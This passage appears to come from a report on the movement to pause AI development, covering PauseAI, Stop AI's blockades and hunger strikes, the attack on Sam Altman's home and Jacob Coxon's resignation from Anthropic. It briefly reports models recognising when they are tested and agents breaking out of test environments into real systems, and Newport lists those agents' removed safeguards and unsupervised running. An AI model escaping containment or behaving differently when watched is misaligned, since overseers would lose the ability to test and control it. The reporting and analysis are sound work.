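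Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must build its organisation before it needs it. They borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the activists Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, an event suddenly brings in far more people than a movement normally has, and only a prepared group can put them to use. The surge of sign-ups in September 2026 seems to have been one, and it came a month before the central organisation expected to run out of money. Fournes is at least 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. However, he is also the person asking for the money, and nobody has yet tried to build a movement against AI on that scale.

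### Who joined

The online communities supplied many of the first organisers. Elmore announced the October 2023 protests on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the forum's own vocabulary. In *TOMORROW*, Elmore (2023) described attending as a "rare impact opportunity" because neither money nor ideas could substitute for a person in the street. German groups still find some of their leaders through effective altruist and AI safety circles. A maths teacher who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia learned about the danger mainly from forum posts and private discussions.

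These communities were better at producing organisers than crowds. Elmore has said that American protests were often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". LessWrong taught habits such as stating a probability and qualifying every claim, which are hard to fit on a placard.

Others came through their work. Fournes had spent about ten years in deep learning when he decided in 2023 that the race to superintelligence was the most urgent danger of the time, and then worked unpaid for PauseAI for two years. Benjamin Schmidt, a leader of the German group, had thought about superintelligence as a computer science student a decade earlier and guessed that it was at least 50 years away. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* reports that ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, changed his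 mind. He gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics. His case supports the rival explanation, though he had known the idea for years before advances in AI made it urgent.

PauseAI UK holds a version of that explanation. It pictures the public as a bell curve, with each person needing a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI. As AI companies improve their systems, more people cross their thresholds and become potential supporters, and the group's job is to give them something to do. The model can explain the small crowds of 2023 to 2025, since few people are at the edge of a bell curve, but it could explain almost any slow start. The model also implies that getting people to worry is the hard part, while the polls suggest that worry was already common.

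The Australian director estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. This is one volunteer's impression, but it fits the Seismic Foundation's message testing, in which messages about jobs and children scored far better than messages about extinction.

### Why many agree and few march

A 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 74 per cent of Britons thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities, and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than people, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). Sixty per cent of Britain's roughly 54 million adults is about 32 million people. The crowd outside DeepMind in June 2025 equalled one in half a million of these apparent supporters, and the thousand or so people who marched in London in November 2026 equalled about one in 32,000.

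Part of the gap exists because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. In one American survey, less than half of one per cent of people named AI as the most important political issue. Such a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that voters don't care, since equally few named Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and politicians know how angry voters become when someone threatens to cut it.

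Most of the gap between agreeing with a protest and attending it would exist on any issue. The Dutch social scientists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a campaign against American cruise missiles that the Dutch government was due to accept. The campaign led up to a mass demonstration in The Hague on 29 October 1983 (Tielen 2021, *Voordat de bom(b) valt*). According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74 per cent of their population sample opposed the missiles, but only 4 per cent attended. So about 95 per cent of the opponents stayed at home, even though the demonstration was a great success.

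Klandermans and Oegema divided the path from opinion to protest into four steps (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013, *The social psychology of protest*). A person must sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and be able to go. Some people drop out at every step, and the losses compound. If half the sympathisers hear about a march, a fifth of those want to go, and half of those manage it, one sympathiser in twenty turns up, which is close to the Dutch result.

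Four per cent of British adults would be more than two million people, so PauseAI loses far more of its sympathisers than the Dutch campaign did. The four steps help to identify where it loses them.

- Sympathy. This is the step where PauseAI does best, though people who want a ban on superhuman AI may not like PauseAI.
- Hearing about it. An organisation with $200,000 a year reaches few people. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, points out that movements often borrow networks that already exist, such as churches, unions and political parties. PauseAI mostly had forums and a chat server.
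- Wanting to go. Dutch sympathisers were more likely to go if they thought the march would have some effect and if they knew others who were going. Low expectations feed on themselves, Klandermans argues, because people who expect a tiny crowd stay at home and so make it tiny.
- Being able to go. Illness and work kept some willing Dutch people away. PauseAI's protests were often outside company offices in a few big cities, which is a long way to travel for most supporters.

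The third step may be the hardest for this cause. Everyone benefits from avoiding extinction, including those who stay at home, so a purely self-interested person would leave the marching to others, which economists call free riding. Movements counter it by offering approval, the feeling of doing right, and company, which Elmore's drinks were meant to provide.

Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe anger as the typical emotion of protest and report that people who see their own side as weak tend to feel fear and withdraw. A warning that everyone may die produces fear more readily than anger, especially when the listener cannot see what a march would change. Anger requires someone to blame for a wrong, which may be why the specific broken promise behind the DeepMind protest was such a useful grievance.

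More people stay out of protest groups because they haven't heard of them or are busy with daily life than because they disagree. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, residents formed a group to keep the plant closed. Only 13 per cent of those who shared its goals took part. Of the rest, 26 per cent had never heard of the group, 18 per cent mentioned family or personal matters, and 4 per cent said the problem wasn't serious.

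Da Rui and Fournes draw on this literature, quoting Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in which northern students went to Mississippi to register black voters. All the applicants believed in the cause, but McAdam found that those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends in the campaign and some experience of organising. PauseAI therefore puts its effort into local groups and leaves mass publicity to others. This is Frickel and Gross's reasoning about laboratories and graduate seminars, applied to people outside academia.

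### Whether to build a mass movement

Some people who want strict rules on AI think building a protest movement is a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that useful policy keeps changing, so a pause at the level of GPT-4 might have made sense in 2023 but would be unworkable now. Experts can quickly drop an outdated demand, but people who joined a movement because of it may feel betrayed. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united voters with very different motives behind one goal, and its organisers could not then lead them to another.

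Leicht adds that nobody can see whether an AI safety movement is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can switch from campaigning for seat belts to campaigning for speed limits and show their members why. No such count exists for the risk of extinction. He expects that without one, the members' other grievances, about big companies, the environment or bias, will take over.

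He also thinks a cultivated movement would spoil existing support. He believes 99 American senators voted to strike out a ban on state AI laws in 2025 because the public opposition looked genuine. If donors had been paying for protest groups, supporters of the ban could have called the opposition fake. Leicht prefers small organisations with a narrow cause, such as Encode, a youth group that has backed laws against sexual images of children.

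Events have partly proved him right. Two months after he wrote, David Sacks called public distrust of AI manufactured, though the money Sacks meant went mostly to research. PauseAI's small budget is a fair defence, because it is hard to present a group with $200,000 a year as a tool of billionaires. A grant of $3.5 million from the usual donors would weaken that defence.

PauseAI's reply begins with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group's position at its conference there in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that further briefings will not get such politicians to act until their voters press them to. They respond to the charge of shifting demands by saying that a pause is a simple enough demand to last, and that they would support a better policy if one appeared. Leicht worries that PauseAI's members might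 not follow them to a new policy.

The charter gives the centre control over what national groups publish, but not over why people join. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to open a conversation about extinction. A supporter would call that good framing, but Leicht could reasonably call it the start of the drift he described.

Supporters of protest also point to the European campaign against genetically modified crops. Most of the public paid little attention to the subject until 1996. Over the next three years, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, and from 1999 Europe approved no new modified crops for about three years. The protests were mostly small, and some were absurd, such as one in which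 activists in superhero costumes occupied Monsanto's headquarters. Much of the alarm came from events with no logical connection to the crops, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests compared the campaign to pause AI with the European campaign against genetically modified crops, drawing on a survey of six historians. The researcher found some encouragement for small groups and advised them to talk about injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise people. But the campaign against the crops had advantages that PauseAI lacked. Green parties in several European governments supported it, and any country could ban the crops without waiting for a treaty. Shoppers also gained little from the crops, whereas millions of people already used AI. The researcher thought a pause unlikely in the short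 term, mainly because the protesters had few political allies. The study found the AI lobby no stronger than the biotechnology lobby had been, but that has changed. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched a network of political committees with more than $100 million.

PauseAI's record so far doesn't fully support either side. Its clearest results in 2025, the signatures of 60 British politicians and 152 German professors, came from a few persistent volunteers. That suggests a small group can win signatures without a mass movement, as Leicht would expect. But signing a letter commits a politician to little, and Bricmont's answer concerned the next step, which would demand more. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly and defeated an industry on which much of the economy depended. That campaign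 still took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to get the trade banned, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

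## Stop AI, hunger strikes and the dispute over direct action

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. They wanted to block doors and risk arrest, but left because the group's leaders did not allow lawbreaking. In 2024 they founded Stop AI in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media.

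The two groups also have different aims. PauseAI wants a halt until developers can show that their systems are safe, so it needs politicians and perhaps companies to negotiate with it. Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence. It expects no agreement with the companies, so it has less to lose by offending them.

### Methods from the climate movement

Reichstadter had used direct action in other movements for years before he used it against AI. Morgan (2026), who interviewed him after he had left Stop AI, describes a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in April 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. He had first thought about the danger of very powerful AI in college, and ChatGPT made it concrete for him, which helps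 to explain why he took up the cause.

Stop AI's approach resembles that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups that blocked roads and accepted arrest. They reasoned that officials can ignore an orderly march, but large numbers of peaceful people willing to go to jail are harder to ignore. Stop AI similarly claims on its website that non-violent movements can win quickly when a large enough group cooperates. Size is a problem for Stop AI, which has never had anything like Extinction Rebellion's numbers.

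Stop AI also confronted people who shared its fears. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester took the stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, one of the speakers, a murderer. Shah chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and the group criticised Yudkowsky online. One of its best-known supporters was Émile Torres, who co-invented the TESCREAL label and had warned that fear of extinction might lead believers to use force. Frickel and Gross would call these confrontations positioning against competitors, in an unusually hostile form.

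### The blockade of OpenAI

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* says that officers cited the protesters and cut the chains, while Transformer says that police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter. Both accounts can be true, because Californian police often release people arrested for minor offences with a citation.

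The defendants hoped to present the extinction argument to a jury at their trial. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena. Stop AI announced that "a jury of normal people" would be asked about the threat for the first time in history.

One case, against the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, reached a verdict. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported on 10 June that jurors had convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), they were not persuaded that the danger from AI justified breaking the law.

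American law sometimes excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Defendants usually have to show that the harm was imminent, that they had no adequate lawful alternative, and that they could reasonably expect the crime to help. Protesters against AI struggle with each requirement. PauseAI was holding lawful protests at the time, and chaining one door for part of a day does not stop a company from training a model. Jurors could have fully believed the warnings about extinction and still convicted Kaufmyn, so the verdict is poor evidence of what ordinary people think about the risk.

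The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which credit for time already served reduced to about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She began the term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) says she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. In February 2026, Reichstadter and another member were still awaiting trial over the February 2025 protests at OpenAI's headquarters.

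Kaufmyn came to the cause through existing protest networks, much as Klandermans would expect, rather than through LessWrong or a student club. She had moved to the Bay Area as a graduate student, drawn by Berkeley's radical politics, and met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a demonstration for the Palestinians. The message fitted what she already believed about corporate power. She told Morgan that the trouble with AI arose because "we have corporations running the world".

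By then other people were using similar methods. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation.

### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes and began to act on his own. On 1 September he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. He asked the company's managers, directors and employees to end their work on general AI at once and to repair the harm it had already done. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Three people in all took part in the hunger strikes.

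Unlike a blockade, which inconveniences employees and passers-by who may resent it, a hunger strike harms only the protester, which makes their sincerity hard to doubt. It puts most pressure on an opponent who would be blamed for a death, such as a prison governor. Anthropic and DeepMind had no such responsibility for people on the pavement, and neither responded.

Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. It drew coverage from Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge and others, but won no concession. He told Morgan that he did not need to reach everybody, only enough people willing to push back. By that standard the strike had some success, since it inspired Trazzi, who later organised one of the 2026 marches.

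### Kirchner and the end of "all doom"

In its early banners and chants, Stop AI told the public that AI would kill everyone. In the autumn of 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who calls himself Yakko and wanted to talk about more than extinction. He thought very frightened people "just kind of shut down", which is close to what van Stekelenburg and Klandermans found about fear.

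Kirchner apparently saw the change as a retreat. Hall says Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when he refused. Hall also says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI said in a statement that Kirchner had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date.

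A member of Stop AI called the police in case Kirchner was a danger to people at AI companies, and on 21 November OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI said it had warned the companies itself, and its members said they knew of no specific threat. Three months later Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing. His friends said he had been under great strain and feared that AI would harm his sister.

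PauseAI immediately said it had no affiliation with him. Its American branch added that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding, though Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to find Kirchner and to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

The group spent the following months trying to become safer for its members. It took advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, which promotes a "regenerative culture" in which activists look after one another to avoid burnout. For its last public event of 2025, the group chose to hold a vigil at San Francisco City Hall rather than outside a company's offices. Members prayed for the safety of everyone, including people who work at AI companies.

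Stop AI's message broadened at the same time. Kaufmyn, by then on its leadership council, said in early 2026 that the group wanted to be honest about extinction and also to talk about autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and the resources that AI consumes. On 14 November 2026 Stop AI marched for an international treaty, with demands that had widened beyond extinction. The group had always wanted a treaty, but it now gave people more reasons to join. Leicht's warning applies here too, since someone who marches over jobs may not care whether the treaty covers superintelligence.

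### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. No one was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where the authorities say he had threatened to burn down the building.

According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), state prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors, who say he travelled to California intending to kill Altman, charged him with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary bombs.

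His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been in an acute mental health crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes her calling the case "a property crime at best". The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Rodriguez reported from the state court hearing on 5 May that he pleaded not guilty. On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, which determines whether the evidence justifies a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on the charges.

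The suspect had a slight connection with PauseAI. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in its public chat over about two years, under a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Two days after the fire, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the house, but they reportedly had no link to Moreno-Gama.

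People who work on AI safety mostly condemned the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users applauded it. Transformer compared the applause with the online following that Luigi Mangione gained after the killing of an American health insurance executive in 2024. The comments show that some people enjoy seeing a rich man attacked, but not whether any of them had thought about superintelligence. They also don't show how many people feel this way, because commenters are self-selected.

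### When a radical flank helps

Sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. The best-known study of its effects, Herbert Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988), traced the income of American civil rights organisations. Outside donations to moderate groups rose in the 1960s as other activists became more militant. Haines thought that companies, foundations and the government preferred moderates to militants and paid to strengthen them. He also thought the opposite could happen, with the public blaming the whole movement for what its radicals did.

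Experiments suggest how both can happen. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking roads or damaging property, supported the movement less because they no longer identified with the protesters. The dilemma is that these tactics also attract attention. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described to 2,772 people an animal rights or climate movement that included a moderate group, and varied whether a second group used radical tactics. When it did, the moderate group looked less radical by comparison and gained support. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

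The two findings are compatible, because people who block a road lose sympathy while a separate group that doesn't may gain some. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a gain outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. Everyone in Britain could see the news, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and something else that month might have raised interest in both organisations.

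In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) found that when an armed group operated alongside a non-violent campaign, it tended to reduce participation and seldom helped the campaign win.

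In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States during the 1960s. Counties near non-violent protests moved slightly towards the Democrats, who had become the party of civil rights. Violent protests had the opposite effect. To separate the effect of violent protests from that of local politics, he used rainfall in April 1968, since rain keeps people indoors regardless of their politics. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans that year, perhaps enough to decide the presidential election.

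### How much of this applies to AI

The contrast effect depends on an audience that has heard of both groups and can tell them apart. Few people had heard of either in 2025, and the names Stop AI and PauseAI are easy to confuse. When Stop AI made national news that November, PauseAI had to use the attention it received to explain that it was a separate group. It had to do so again after the Altman attack. Stop AI's insults to effective altruists may have helped by making the distance between the groups visible, though mainly to people who already knew both.

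Kaufmyn's jail term might have offered a better test, since a jailed 69-year-old teacher is a sympathetic figure. PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged a few weeks later, but its director credited Coxon, and nothing links the surge to Kaufmyn.

Research on protest against AI still consists mostly of case studies. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades, residents blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri, and employees' protests ended Google's contracts under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Success was often partial or reversible. It depended on factors such as whether people could identify a tangible harm and who caused it, whether the challengers built a coalition, and whether the institution had an affordable alternative.

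Stop AI does badly on most of these. Nobody has yet suffered the harm it fears most, and a company whose business is building advanced AI has no cheap substitute for it. Concerns about jobs and surveillance are more tangible, so there is reason to expect the wider list of demands to work better. But Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases and stopped collecting when new ones added no new patterns. Their sample can show how disputes over AI unfold, but not how often protest works, let alone whether a blockade works better than a petition.

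### Whether the extinction frame invites violence

If AI is about to kill everyone, then harming one executive to prevent it can look like the lesser evil. The trolley problem uses the same reasoning, with someone diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Bostrom's calculations, in which a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs millions of lives, make the case for harm look stronger. According to The Advocate, court filings describe a document in Moreno-Gama's possession that referred to "our impending extinction" and advocated violence. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because he had said on podcasts that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would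 want to shut the work down.

However, the reasoning fails because it depends on violence reducing the risk. An attack on one executive would leave the other companies racing, bring sympathy to the victim and discredit the people trying to get a treaty. Someone who fears extinction and thinks about consequences therefore has strong reasons to oppose violence, apart from its being wrong. A person in a mental health crisis may not reason that far, which is why the defence's account matters. If that account is right, the crisis may have centred on the extinction argument without being caused by it.

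Transformer replies that silence would be more dangerous than organising, because a movement gives frightened people something to do and makes them less likely to act alone. Climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, and oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably produced attackers. The comparison is imperfect because climate change unfolds over decades, which gives a worried person time for elections and lawsuits. A warning that AI may kill everyone by 2027 leaves little time for either, and Ellen's complaint was about that kind of date.

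The two cases from 2025 and 2026 support parts of both views. As far as has been reported, Moreno-Gama's only contact with PauseAI was occasional messages in an open chat room. Local groups provide much more sustained contact, so his case is little evidence of whether they work. Kirchner, who founded Stop AI, had more of that contact than almost anyone, and it did not keep him committed to non-violence. But because of it, people who knew him noticed, refused him money, expelled him and warned the police. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could see he was depressed and had wanted to help, but that "he was always very guarded".

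## The resignation of Jacob Coxon from Anthropic

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters and asked the company's employees to stop their work. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic employee, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

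Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they wanted to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He added that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people admit more fear in private than to reporters. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

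According to Axios' *Scoop*, he feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners, though he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He did not accuse the company of misconduct. Models were also getting harder to monitor. They can now recognise when researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) adds that he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems.

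The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). By 13 September they had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so the views came from a smaller number of people, many of whom will have scrolled past. Still, the warning reached people who don't follow technology. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

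### A senior colleague agrees

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

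Others at the company supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, as writing that concern generally rises with seniority. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", though paddo points out that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

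Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. His ten-year period ends in 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, and Coxon gave no probability. A week later, Foot's report on the protests described warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, a claim neither man had made. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate of the chance of an unprecedented event. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers give much lower figures, some of them effectively zero.

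### Why this warning travelled

Coxon's message was not new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared his departure with earlier ones, two of which also began with posts on X.

| Date | Who | Warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
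| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days |

Being an insider does not by itself explain the difference. Leike had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, and Sharma had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, while Coxon was little known and had only just joined the company. Unlike them, Coxon had helped to make the models more capable, so he was criticising his own work, whereas listeners may expect a safety researcher to worry. But Hinton had also criticised his own work in 2023, and he was far more famous.

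Coxon also gave up money to make his warning. Economists call a signal costly when people who did not mean it would be unlikely to pay for it. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares become theirs to keep, and Coxon left two months short of that. The company was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a great deal. He still held shares in OpenAI, though a warning that slowed the industry would reduce their value too.

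The sacrifice made him easier to believe, but it probably did not start the spread of the posts. He told Axios about the shares the day after he resigned, and when the interview appeared the posts already had more than 115 million views, about two thirds of their total by 13 September.

Hubinger's agreement came early enough to matter more. A company can usually describe a departing critic as disgruntled or badly informed, but that is much harder when the person in charge of the problem supports him and stays in the job. Lichtenberg counts this support among the concrete differences from earlier cases. But Hubinger may have replied because the posts were already spreading, in which case his reply was partly a result of their success. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so it was already public that senior people took the danger seriously, but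 Hubinger's admission that there was no plan was more startling.

The explanation based on AI incidents fits the timing best. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Leike and Sharma had both spoken before then, when few people had seen an AI system do anything similar. Forlini (2026) argued in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the break-in at Hugging Face gave the public a tangible example.

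But other insiders also spoke after the break-ins, with less effect. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' statement in July. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Coxon, however, reached the general public. The break-ins probably made people more receptive, but they still needed something to react to. The surge in PauseAI UK's sign-ups fits this, since it began in the week of Coxon's posts, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

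The public had also turned against the AI industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71 per cent of respondents opposed a data centre in their area. Majority opposition first appeared in three separate trackers in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. The proposition on framing needs independent measures like these polls, but they mostly concern electricity bills and land, so they show hostility to the companies and not fear of extinction.

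Coxon was also plainer than Sharma. According to Gizmodo, Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and explained them in a footnote about a "poly-crisis". Sharma planned to write, study poetry and "become invisible". Coxon named one danger and a date that most readers expect to live to see, and he gave interviews straight away. His success seems to conflict with the Seismic Foundation's test, in which extinction was the least compelling of six themes, although people may share an alarming post without finding it convincing.

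Chance may account for much of the rest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and so repeat it to others. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, and that something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start it. By September 2026 all four factors favoured Coxon, but one success is not enough to tell how much each contributed or whether a similar post would succeed again.

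### Downing Street and Dreamforce

Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, more than 70 parliamentarians urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

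PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street the following week. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) to the Wednesday. Foot did not estimate the size of the crowd. The group wanted the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI. Miller argued that this would be easier than tackling climate change, because nobody would have to give up using energy. On 15 September Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology, though she promised only to work with international partners.

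The group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on Thursday 17 September, the last day of Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind a year earlier, planned a route from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's and then to City Hall. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had both just called for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded. He therefore asked the mayor and the city's board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on the most advanced models within San Francisco. Even if the city had agreed, it could have done little, because a company can train its models elsewhere.

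Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to the September march. Ten weeks earlier, before Coxon was widely known, a march in the same city had drawn hundreds, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. Thirteen groups joined that march, which was on a Saturday afternoon, whereas the September march was on a Thursday morning at a few days' notice. The difference fits Klandermans's account of protest. News can produce sympathy quickly, but a large march also takes time, organisers and a day when people are free.

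### Newport and other sceptics

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thought the Anthropic employees were really describing something much narrower than "AI". An agent, he explained, is an ordinary program that tells a language model its goal and situation, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents, and nobody worries about them. The ones behind the summer's break-ins had four unusual features:

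- They had tools and information for hacking.
- Their makers had removed the safeguards that normally lead the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- The program had few or no limits on which suggestions it would carry out.
- They ran for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

Newport argued that the companies could stop building this type of agent at once with almost no loss of revenue. He guessed that they continue because their leaders have a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence will save the world. He doubted that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, though he thought they can do great harm.

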